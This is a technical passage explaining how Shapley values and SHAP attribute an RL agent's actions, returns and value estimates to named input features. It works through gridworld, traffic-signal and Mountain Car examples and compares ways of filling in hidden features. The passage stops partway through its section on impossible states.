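# Applying SHAP feature attribution to non-visual inputs of reinforcement learning policies

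## Policies, feature vectors and Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing the output of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. Each input gets a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the model's actual output and the output expected without knowing any of the inputs. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 to explain predictions. The method uses a rule from cooperative game theory, the study of how players share what they earn together, that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

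Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting and collecting rewards. The rule of behaviour it learns can be hard to inspect because it is often a neural network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers that try to make such programs understandable, and lists SHAP among the tools that researchers have adopted from work on explaining classifiers. SHAP is well suited to problems in which the program's input is a short list of named measurements, such as joint angles, queue lengths or voltages.

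### A car with two sensors

In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a standard test problem, a car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. The program that drives is the *agent*; the valley and the car's mechanics make up the *environment*. At every time step the agent receives an *observation* of two numbers, the car's position along the horizontal axis (from −1.2 to 0.6 metres) and its velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07). It answers with an *action*, a push between −1 (full force to the left) and 1 (full force to the right). The environment then updates both numbers:

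$$\text{velocity}_{t+1} = \text{velocity}_t + 0.0015\,\text{push}_t - 0.0025\cos(3\,\text{position}_t)$$

$$\text{position}_{t+1} = \text{position}_t + \text{velocity}_{t+1}$$

The cosine term represents gravity, which is stronger than the engine on the steep part of the hill. At position 0, gravity reduces the velocity by 0.0025 in each step, while a full push to the right adds only 0.0015. A car at rest in the valley therefore cannot drive straight up the hill. It has to back up the left slope first to build up speed. The sensible push at a given position depends on which way the car is already moving, so choosing it requires both the position and velocity sensors.

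The *state* is the complete situation of the environment. For this car, the two numbers describe the state fully, so the state and the observation are the same. In other problems, the agent's sensors capture only part of the state.

After each action the environment also returns a *reward*. Here it is a fuel charge of 0.1 times the square of the push, plus a bonus of 100 in the step that brings the car to position 0.45, where the episode ends. (It also ends after 999 steps if the car never gets there.) The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards discounted:

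$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a car that reaches the goal after 100 steps at full force gets a return of 90, which is a reward of 100 minus a fuel penalty of 10.

A *policy* is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. Many learning algorithms also maintain a *value function*, which estimates the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its policy. A variant, the action-value function, estimates the expected return after one particular action in that state. Both value functions can take the same two sensor readings as the policy, but they output estimated returns instead of actions or action probabilities. For the same observation, the policy might output a push of 0.8 and the value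 function an expected return of 88.

### Inputs with names and units

Each number in the observation is a *feature*, and the list of them is a feature vector. The documentation for Gym's *Inverted Pendulum*, a similar problem, gives a unit for every entry: metres for the cart's position, radians for the pole's angle, and metres per second and radians per second for the two velocities. A pixel in a camera image has no such fixed meaning, since it may show the car at one moment and empty sky at the next, and no single pixel matters much.

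Explanation methods for images often work around this by scoring patches. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, divides an image into "superpixels" and blanks a patch by filling it with the average of its neighbours, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Someone still has to decide what the highlighted patches depict. The car example doesn't need that step, because a score of 0.5 for position already refers to a specific sensor reading, and an engineer can compare it with what they would expect from the physics.

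The lists also tend to be short, two entries for the car and four for the pendulum, which helps with the computation.

Feature vectors are awkward because their entries are often physically linked. The car's next position is its present position plus its velocity. When the car hits the wall at the left end, the environment sets its velocity to zero, so no car is ever at −1.2 and still moving left. Keeping the position fixed and substituting a random velocity can easily create that impossible state, and the policy will still return a push for it, even though it never encountered the state in training. Staying within the published sensor ranges does not prevent this. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, another balancing task, the listed range for the pole's angle extends to 24 degrees either way, but the episode ends once the pole leans more than 12 degrees.

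### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a *characteristic function* v, which gives the worth of every *coalition* (subset of the players). *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of a 100-seat parliament in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. A coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise. No party has a majority alone, but any two together do.

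A party's Shapley value is the average change it causes on arrival when the parties enter the chamber one at a time in random order. Only the second party to arrive changes anything. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with two seats. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined the value this way, as the worth a player can be expected to add when all orders of arrival are equally likely.

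Written over coalitions instead of orders, the value of player i among n players is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

where F is the set of all players and |C| the size of coalition C. The bracket on the right is what i adds to C. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i: they can line up in |C|! ways, and the players who come after i in (n − |C| − 1)! ways.

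To explain a policy, the features become the players. A coalition is then a subset of features that count as known while the rest stay hidden, and the characteristic function gives the output to be explained for every such subset. (Researchers who train several agents in one environment also use Shapley values to share credit for a team's reward, but there the players are whole agents, which is a separate use of the same formula.)

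Suppose a policy for the car answers some observation with 1.0, a full push to the right. Suppose also that its output is 0.2 with nothing known, 0.6 with only the position known and 0.4 with only the velocity known. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Position adds | Velocity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Position, then velocity | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Velocity, then position | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
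| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Position gets a score of 0.5 and velocity 0.3, which add up to the output's change of 0.8, from 0.2 to 1.0. The scores are in the unit of the output, here force on the throttle's scale, so the score of a feature measured in metres can be compared with that of a feature measured in metres per second.

Position alone raises the output by 0.4, and velocity alone raises it by 0.2. When the policy has both readings, the output rises by a further 0.2, which the Shapley value splits equally, so position scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Each score therefore combines a feature's effect on its own with its share of the joint effect, and the two parts cannot be recovered from the score alone. The score is also not a slope, so position's 0.5 cannot be used to predict how the push would change if the car were ten centimetres further on. The scores apply only to this observation,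 and position may have a negative score under the same policy at another point in the valley.

### Four axioms

Averaging over orders is one way of dividing 0.8 among two sensors, and there are infinitely many others. The usual argument for this one is that no other rule satisfies four conditions together. Beechey and colleagues restate them for the probability that a policy assigns to an action:

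- *Efficiency*: the features' values add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- *Linearity*: if an agent follows one policy with probability α and another the rest of the time, a feature's value for the mixture is the same weighted mixture of its values for the two policies.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
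- *Nullity*: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms as Beechey and colleagues state them, although they remark that it does. Suppose the car also had a thermometer that its policy ignores. Dividing the 0.8 into three equal parts would satisfy efficiency, linearity and symmetry, yet credit the thermometer with about 0.27. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) show that those three axioms, together with a condition weaker than nullity on players who add nothing, allow a family of rules that combine the Shapley value with equal division. The slip is understandable because efficiency is a stronger condition in Shapley's original set of three axioms, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*. It requires that if a group of players by itself determines the worth of every coalition, the group's values add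 up to its own worth. This leaves nothing for an idle player, so the original efficiency axiom already implies nullity.

Nullity is the most useful axiom for someone who wants to know which sensors a policy uses, but how much it guarantees depends on how features are hidden. If the thermometer's reading happens to rise and fall with the car's position, then with some ways of hiding features, the thermometer adds something to a coalition even though the policy never uses it.

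### From Štrumbelj and Kononenko to SHAP

Treating the inputs of a single prediction as players in a game predates SHAP. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) addresses a defect in the general-purpose methods of the time, which hid one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved. In the logical expression "1 OR 1", the result is still certain to be 1 when either input is hidden, so both inputs score zero even though they alone determine the result. The Shapley value also includes the empty coalition, in which both inputs are hidden. If all values are equally likely, the chance of a 1 is then 3/4, so the first input revealed adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input gets 1/8.

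On the car's policy, hiding one feature at a time errs the other way, by attributing too much. It gives position 0.6 and velocity 0.4, which add up to 1.0, but the change is only 0.8.

In earlier work, Štrumbelj and Kononenko retrained the model on every subset of features, which becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. Their 2010 method keeps the trained model and averages its output over substitute values for the hidden features. It also samples random orders for adding features instead of going through every order. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, extended the method to any classification or regression model. Results from their experiment with 122 participants suggest that the explanations improved people's understanding of a model.

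So by 2014 the formula, the axioms and a workable sampling algorithm were all in place. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, presents itself openly as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. What Lundberg and Lee added in 2017 was, to begin with, a common frame. They observed that six existing methods, LIME among them, all explain a prediction by a sum with one term per feature:

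$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, and M is the number of features. They then proved that, for a given definition of "missing", only the Shapley values give an explanation of this form with three properties. The terms must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A missing feature must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition, that feature's score must not fall (consistency). LIME with its usual settings violates local accuracy or consistency.

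SHAP added KernelSHAP, which estimates all the scores at once with a weighted linear regression, along with faster estimators for particular kinds of model and a software package. The method reached reinforcement learning through that package. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), earlier studies simply applied SHAP to an agent's policy or value function.

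The claim that the result was the best form of explanation was contentious, according to one reviewer who otherwise praised KernelSHAP in the reviews that NeurIPS (2017) published with the paper. The reviewer gave the example of a neuron that outputs zero because the image does not match its pattern. A person might call every pixel unimportant, whereas SHAP may give some pixels positive scores and others negative scores. Similarly, if the car's policy returns a push of zero and the baseline is 0.2, position might score +0.6 and velocity −0.8. For control problems this looks more like a strength than a fault, because it distinguishes two strong influences that offset each other from two sensors that do not matter.

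### What the theorem leaves open

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that Lundberg and Lee's theorem takes the characteristic function as given, so the attribution is unique only once that function has been chosen. For a policy, choosing the function involves two decisions, and a third concerns the computation.

Applying SHAP to a policy requires choosing which output to explain, such as the push the agent applies, the probability of an action or the expected return. A feature can matter a great deal for one of these and not at all for another.

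One must also decide how to hide a feature. The car's policy needs both position and velocity, so getting the 0.6 "with only the position known" requires filling in the velocity. The main options are to use velocities drawn without regard to the position (marginal fill-in) or to average over states that agree with the known position (conditional fill-in). Beechey and colleagues show how much the handling of hidden features can matter with two imaginary vehicles at a junction, where a road sign gives a direction and a distance. Both vehicles always turn right when they can read the whole sign and choose at random when they can read none of it. With only the distance visible, vehicle A still chooses at random, while vehicle B turns right. For A, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance 0. For B, each gets 0.25. The vehicles behave identically when the whole sign is visible, and their explanations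 differ only because of how they are assumed to behave in a situation that may never arise.

Finally, one must decide how to approximate the sum. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so twenty features make more than a million, and the output for each coalition is usually an average over many substitute values. Sampling reduces the computation but introduces some error. More computing time reduces that error, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of output or an unsuitable way of hiding features.

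## Which output of the agent is explained

Beechey and colleagues' SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) distinguishes three ways an input feature, such as a sensor reading, can matter to an agent, and defines a characteristic function for each. A *behaviour explanation* divides the chosen action, or its probability, among the features. An *outcome explanation* divides the return the agent actually obtains, and a *prediction explanation* divides an estimate of that return, such as the one a value function makes.

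Saulières also sorts explanation methods by target, but that survey's targets are a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. The three SVERL explanations all concern one state at a time and differ in which number they divide among the state's features.

### The action

For an agent that chooses from a finite list of actions, the number to explain is the probability π(a | s) that the policy gives to action a in state s. The policy only defines this probability when every feature is present. To extend it to a coalition C, Beechey and colleagues average over the states that agree with s on the known features:

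$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Here s_C stands for the values of the known features. The weight on each state s′ that agrees with s_C is the time the agent spends in s′ divided by the total time it spends in states that agree with s_C.

In one example, an agent walks clockwise around a two-by-two grid and observes the number and colour of its square. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, but the agent leaves square 3 to the north and square 4 to the west. When the agent is on square 3 and neither feature is known, the probability of going north is 0.25, because it spends equal time on the four squares and leaves each in a different direction. Knowing only the colour raises the probability to 0.5, and knowing only the number raises it to 1. The Shapley values are therefore 0.625 for the number and 0.125 for the colour.

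Each action has its own set of scores. For west, which would be a mistake on square 3, the number gets −0.375 and the colour gets +0.125. So the colour raises the probability of the right move and a wrong one by the same amount, and a chart of the scores for the chosen action alone would not show this. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 in every coalition, so a feature's scores across all actions add up to zero.

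Continuous actions, such as the car's push, need a different output, because a policy that draws its action from a smooth distribution gives any exact value a probability of zero. Many such policies output the mean μ(s) of a normal distribution with a fixed variance, from which the agent then draws its action. Beechey and colleagues explain the mean:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\mu(s')$$

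The scores of 0.5 for the car's position and 0.3 for its velocity were of this kind. Beechey and colleagues give no worked example for continuous actions, such as joint torques or throttle positions, because estimating these averages over a continuous range of states was outside the scope of their paper.

The average push is a possible action, but the policy may never take it. If the policy pushes full left and full right equally often across the states that share the known position, the average is zero, which would let the car coast. Explaining the mean also leaves out the spread of the policy's actions. This doesn't matter if the variance is fixed, as assumed here, but some policies vary the spread from state to state, and a feature that affected only the spread would get a SHAP value of zero.

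Averaging actions is meaningless when the numbers are only labels. Suppose a program stores north, east, south and west as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its policy returns the label of the chosen action. SHAP will accept that function because its output is a number. If the agent would choose north in half of the states that agree with the known features and south in the other half, the average label is 1, which stands for east, an action the agent would choose in none of those states. If it would choose north in half and east in the other half, the average is 0.5, which doesn't stand for any action. Renumbering the directions would also change the SHAP scores, even though the policy would be the same.

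Beechey and colleagues raised this objection in 2023. Explaining the probability of each action separately avoids the problem. This also works for a deterministic policy, where the chosen action has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. Averaging the action labels is harmless when there are exactly two actions, coded 0 and 1, because the average is the probability of the action coded 1.

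### The return the agent obtains

A feature may determine which way an agent turns even when both directions are equally good. Finding out whether the feature affects the return requires running the agent without it and measuring the return.

The outcome explanation does this in a deliberately narrow way. It makes the agent act on partial information in the state being explained and lets it act normally everywhere else:

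$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right], \qquad \mu_C(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} \pi_C(a \mid s) & \text{if } s_t = s \\ \pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The calculation starts from the action probabilities π_C(a | s) of the behaviour explanation. If these include an action that is impossible in s, such as marking an occupied square in a board game, its probability becomes zero and the others increase so that the total is still one. The agent starts in s and draws an action from these probabilities. From the next state, it sees all the features and follows its usual policy, but if it returns to s, it again sees only the features in C. The characteristic function is the agent's average return over many such runs. Only the features the agent can observe in s change between coalitions, so any difference in return must come from them.

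Beechey and colleagues show the effect in a small grid where the agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the goal. From state 1 the agent should go east to state 2, then north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. If it moves into a wall, it loses a point and stays in place. Episodes start in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, so the agent spends 1/7 of its time in state 1 and 2/7 in each of the other three.

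When the agent knows both coordinates, it gets from state 1 to the goal in four moves, for a return of 6. If it knows neither, it goes north into the wall with probability 6/7. It wastes six moves on average before it goes east, which lowers the return to 0. If it knows only the y-coordinate, it can't tell state 1 from state 2, and it goes east with probability 1/3. It then wastes two moves on average, for a return of 4. If it knows only the x-coordinate, it can identify state 1, and the return is 6. The Shapley values are therefore 4 for x and 2 for y.

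The rule about coming back to s has a large effect here. If the agent lacked the features only for its first move, the return with no features known would be about 5.1 instead of 0.

In state 2, where the agent should go north, x gets about +0.33 and y about −0.17. An agent that knows neither x nor y goes north with probability 6/7. Learning y alone makes state 1 more likely and lowers that probability to 2/3, so the negative score is correct because this information makes the agent perform worse. Beechey and colleagues (2023) find the same effect in the Taxi problem, in which a driver has to fetch a passenger and then deliver them. Before the pick-up, the passenger's destination has a negative score because a driver who knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to set off towards the destination too early.

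Behaviour scores for the best action are not a reliable guide to such effects. In another grid from the 2023 paper, the x-coordinate adds more than the y-coordinate to the probability of the best action in one state, yet the two contribute equally to the return. The x-coordinate also makes the worst action more likely, which cancels its advantage.

Hiding a feature in only one state has a drawback when measurements are continuous. The car in the valley almost never returns to exactly the same position and velocity, so hiding its velocity in one state hides it for only one time step. Reversing a full push for one step changes the velocity by only 0.003, and the policy can start correcting the error in the next step. The velocity could therefore have a small outcome score in every state even though the car cannot climb the hill without using it. Beechey and colleagues also define a version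 that hides a feature in every state, which measures what the agent would earn if the sensor were missing altogether.

Outcome explanations are also harder to compute, because the returns they require can't be read from the trained network. Each coalition defines a slightly different policy, whose return must be calculated or simulated. For the puzzle game Minesweeper, with about 175,000 states, Beechey and colleagues estimated these returns by playing games to the end.

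### An estimate of the return

The prediction explanation starts from a function v̂(s) that estimates the return from state s, and averages it over the states that agree with the known features:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat{v}(s')$$

The formula is the same as for behaviour, except that an estimated return replaces the action probability. An action-value function can replace v̂ in the same way.

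The prediction explanation is easy to confuse with the outcome explanation because both concern the return. In the outcome explanation, features are hidden from the agent, which then acts differently and may get a lower return. In the prediction explanation, the agent still observes everything and behaves as usual, and features are hidden only from the forecaster that predicts its return.

The forecaster may be the agent's own value network or an outside observer, who may use information that the agent ignores. The estimate can also be wrong. If a value network wrongly predicts a high return whenever one sensor reads zero, the prediction explanation will attribute the high estimate to that sensor. This attribution is correct because the explanation is of the estimate.

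### One road sign, three answers

Beechey and colleagues compute all three explanations for a vehicle that navigates by road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. The second sign points left and shows 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and reaches its destination. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arrival adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally short route, but turning right at the second would take the vehicle off the map and end the episode.

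The two features are the arrow's direction and the distance. The vehicle visits each junction once per trip, so when neither feature is known, it is equally likely to be at either junction. Either feature alone identifies the junction, so direction and distance always get equal scores in this example.

| Junction | Output explained | Both known | Only one known | Neither known | Score of each feature |
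|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First | Return obtained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Return predicted | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return obtained | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Second | Return predicted | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the same arrow gets a positive, a zero and a negative score, depending on which output is explained. Its score for the action is 0.25 because it makes the vehicle turn right. Its score for the return is zero because the other route is just as short. Its score for the forecast is −0.25 because only the junction farther from the destination has an arrow to the right, so the arrow indicates that the vehicle still has two penalized turns ahead instead of one. The negative score does not mean that turning right was a bad idea or that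 the sign was misleading.

At the second junction, the outcome and prediction rows differ only in the column where neither feature is known. A vehicle that cannot read the sign turns left half the time, earning 9, and otherwise leaves the map, earning −1, for an average of 4. An observer who cannot read the sign knows that the vehicle can and is unsure only about which junction it has reached, so the observer predicts 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. The outcome scores are ten times as large because they account for wrong turns, which earn −1 instead of 9, and the prediction scores do not.

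If a vehicle ignores the distance, like vehicle A in the earlier comparison, the direction would get the whole outcome score of 5 at the second junction and the distance would get none.

### What the early applications explained

The first researchers to apply SHAP to reinforcement learning worked on specific engineering problems and did not have this vocabulary. Beechey and colleagues sort those early papers by what they explain and find none that explains outcomes.

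Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, used real traffic data to train an agent to control the traffic lights at a roundabout. The agent chooses among 11 phases, each a combination of lights for the entries and the circulating lanes. They first compared the agent's preferred phases with the actual traffic and assessed whether the agent reacted to the road detectors' readings. They then used SHAP to estimate how those readings affected the choice of phase. They conclude that even a complex policy can be meaningfully explained in terms of traffic volumes and lane occupancy.

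Beechey and colleagues class this work as a behaviour explanation because it attributes the probabilities of the actions. Explaining probabilities was the right choice because the numbers of the 11 phases are only labels. Averaging phases 1 and 11 would have given phase 6, which might serve a different part of the roundabout. Beechey and colleagues object that the paper does not specify which traffic states supply the values for hidden detectors. An engineer reading the scores needs to know this, because a moderate queue is long for the night but short for rush hour, so the choice of states could change the sign of its score.

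*Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan, 2021) combined SHAP with deep Q-learning. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the return of every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Compared with lights on a fixed schedule, the paper's controller improved travel time by 21.49%, waiting time by 27.97% and speed by 20.87%. These improvements are not evidence for the explanations. The code, published by ramos-ai as *Explainable DeepRL Traffic Lights*, uses the traffic simulator CityFlow.

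Schreiber and colleagues write that their approach can "explain its policy" by giving the impact of each feature on each action, but Beechey and colleagues classify the paper as explaining a value function. Both descriptions are partly right. In deep Q-learning, the estimated returns determine the action, so there is no separate policy network to explain. But attributing one action's estimated return to the features does not fully explain the agent's choice, which depends on the estimates for all the actions.

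Suppose the network estimates a return of −40 for giving green to the north–south road and −42 for the east–west road, and that heavy traffic throughout the area has lowered both estimates by 10. The feature that measures overall traffic then gets a score of −10 for each action. This may be the largest score of any feature, even though overall traffic has no influence on which road gets the green light. The choice depends only on the difference of 2 between the estimates. Because Shapley values are linear, subtracting a feature's score for one action from its score for the other gives its contribution to that difference, which for overall traffic is zero. This correction needs only the SHAP values already computed for the Q-network's actions. The resulting scores explain the gap between the two estimates, which is closer to the agent's behaviour than either estimate alone, but they do not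 show whether the action with the higher estimate actually leads to a higher return.

Beechey and colleagues also list *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022; online 2021) and an earlier 2020 paper on the same problem as applying SHAP to the value function. The scores in both papers are therefore prediction explanations, which are easy to mistake for explanations of the controller's actions. Emergency control means the measures that keep an electricity grid stable after a disturbance. A low voltage may reduce the expected return because grids with low voltages tend to develop problems whatever the controller does. An operator who wants to know which reading led the controller to disconnect customers needs an attribution of that action.

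Most of the early papers listed by Beechey and colleagues explain the action itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, by Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, does this for an agent that controls a vehicle's speed, so the action is a continuous quantity. Explaining such an action directly is valid and equivalent to explaining the mean of a normal distribution with zero variance. The same approach would fail if the vehicle had to choose between numbered manoeuvres.

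Traffic lights remain a test case. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) still describes the opacity of deep reinforcement learning as a problem for safety-critical infrastructure such as traffic control.

### Why value-function scores are not performance scores

Reading an explanation of a prediction as a statement about performance can lead to errors in either direction, and Beechey and colleagues (2023) give an example of each.

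In the first, Gridworld-A, the agent moves on two rows of two squares, with the goal beyond the second row. Every move subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10. The best action in every square is north. Going north leads to a return of 8 from states 1 and 2, in the first row, and 9 from states 3 and 4. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 and visits all four states equally often.

One output that SHAP can explain is the estimated return of an action, such as going north from state 1. When neither coordinate is known, the estimate is the average over the four states, 8.5. Learning that y is 1 narrows the possibilities to states 1 and 2 and lowers the estimate to 8, a change of −0.5. If x is already known, the agent must be in state 1 or 3, and the average is still 8.5. Learning y then lowers the estimate to 8, which is also a change of −0.5. The Shapley value of y is the average of these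 two changes, −0.5, and the Shapley value of x is zero.

Yet the y-coordinate has no effect on what the agent does or earns. The policy selects north everywhere, so the agent goes north from state 1 and gets 8 whichever coordinates it sees. The outcome explanation therefore gives both features zero. An engineer who removed the y sensor because the −0.5 seemed to show that it was hurting the agent would find no change in performance.

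The second example is Tic-Tac-Toe, with the nine squares of the board as features. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw, which is worth 0, while a loss would be worth −1. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent has two marks in a line, and the agent must block the third square. The value function is zero in every state the agent reaches, so its average is zero for every coalition, and explaining it gives all nine squares a score of zero. In the outcome explanation, the opponent's two squares have the highest scores, because an agent that could not see them would sometimes fail to block and lose.

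Both examples are extreme, because one has a constant policy and the other a constant value function. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that such problems are uncommon. They therefore also compared the two kinds of score in every state of a randomly constructed 80-state grid, where they had not made either function constant on purpose, and found persistent differences there too.

The 2023 paper concludes that attributions of a value function have no relation to an agent's performance or behaviour. Its examples justify only the weaker claim that one cannot infer performance from such scores. The two may still be related in a particular problem, as they are in a dice game from the 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues. A player rolls two dice and may re-roll either, both or neither. After each decision the game ends with probability 0.5, and pays 1 if the dice add up to at least 10. The best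 policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. For a roll of 3 and 6, the prediction explanation gives the 3 a score of −0.22 and the 6 a score of +0.23. Over all possible rolls, a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

This works because a die with a negative score shows a number that tends to go with low returns, and the player can change that number without penalty. The prediction scores in Minesweeper are equally clear, with opened squares raising the estimate and unopened ones lowering it. Unopened squares tend to mean more uncertainty about the mines, and so a higher risk of hitting one. This pattern is useful for understanding the value function, but it does not show which square the agent should rely on for its next move. The behaviour and outcome explanations do, by giving the highest score to the one clue that determines where the second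 mine is.

A value-function attribution explains how each feature moves the estimated return away from its average, assuming the agent will see all its features when it acts. This is the right explanation for someone who wants to know why a value network predicts a low return in a situation, or which readings accompany high and low estimates. It can also help to find a network that bases its estimates on the wrong sensor.

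A feature that the agent badly needs may still have a strongly negative score. In a simplified version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, Beechey and colleagues have an agent guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the correct position. Two codes remain, AB and BA, so it can expect to lose half a point. If the clue had been zero, only BB would have remained, and the agent could have expected to lose nothing. The clue therefore lowers the estimated return and has a large negative score in the prediction explanation. But it also rules out two of the four possible codes, and it has a large positive score in the behaviour and outcome explanations.

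## What the policy is given when a feature is hidden

The car's policy needs both sensor readings, so an explanation has to supply something in place of whichever one is hidden. The formulas for behaviour and prediction explanations do this by averaging over the states that agree with the known features. Researchers disagree about whether this is the right method, and several alternatives exist.

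### A fixed value

The simplest option is to replace each hidden feature with a constant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this Baseline Shapley. It needs only one run of the policy per coalition and no recorded data, but the scores depend heavily on the constant. If a car's hidden velocity is replaced with zero, the policy responds as if the car were standing still, rather than as if its velocity were unknown. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a baseline of all zeros can produce counterintuitive scores for this reason.

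Each feature's average is a less arbitrary constant, but any feature already at its average then gets a score of zero. The car swings back and forth, so its average velocity is close to zero. At the top of each swing, where the car briefly stops, velocity would get a score near zero even if the policy depends on it heavily. A special code for "missing" doesn't help either because, as Beechey and colleagues point out, an agent that never encountered the code in training won't have learned that it means information is missing.

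A fixed value works well when there is a natural point of comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. An engineer could similarly use a plant's normal operating point as the baseline and ask why the controller is opening a valve further than usual. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, for a given baseline, their method is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms, but the proof does not help with choosing the baseline. One axiom requires that a temperature get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

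### Averaging over recorded states

The other common options average the policy's output over many substitute values. Marginal fill-in takes a recorded observation, overwrites the known features with their values in the state being explained, and runs the policy on the mixture. The average over all recordings is the value of the coalition:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s')\,\pi(a \mid s_C, s'_{\bar{C}})$$

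Here s_C denotes the known features of the state being explained, and s′_C̄ denotes the hidden features of the recorded state. The hidden values all come from the same recorded state, so they are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the known values.

Conditional fill-in uses only recorded states that already match the known features, so it doesn't overwrite any values. Beechey and colleagues justify this choice by proving that, of all policies that use only the known features, the conditional average has the smallest mean squared deviation from the original policy over the states the agent visits.

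If the hidden features are independent of the known ones, the two methods give the same result. When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined the coalition values by conditional averages, but their estimator, KernelSHAP, assumes independence and draws the hidden values marginally. Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023 that the earlier reinforcement learning studies had used the SHAP package and so had implicitly assumed that their sensors were independent.

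### One policy, two answers

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal case in which the methods disagree. A policy receives two features, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. Both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. The state to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

| Known features | Output, marginal fill-in | Output, conditional fill-in |
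|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of x2** | **0** | **0.25** |

The methods differ only when x2 is known and x1 is hidden. Marginal fill-in draws x1 from all the recordings, so x1 equals 1 in half the draws and the output averages 0.5. Conditional fill-in draws x1 only from the recordings in which x2 is 1. Those recordings all have x1 equal to 1 too, so the output is 1, and x2 gets half the credit even though the policy ignores it.

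This does not break the nullity axiom, because x2 adds something to a coalition. Knowing x2 alone raises the output from 0.5 to 1. A thermometer whose reading rises and falls with the car's position also adds something in this way.

The two vehicles at the junction differ in the same way. For a policy that follows the arrow and ignores the distance, marginal fill-in gives vehicle A's coalition values, and conditional fill-in gives vehicle B's.

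### Impossible states

Filling in the marginal column required running the policy on (1, 0) and (0, 1), two states that never occur. The formula "output x1" gives a definite output for these states, but a trained network could return anything.

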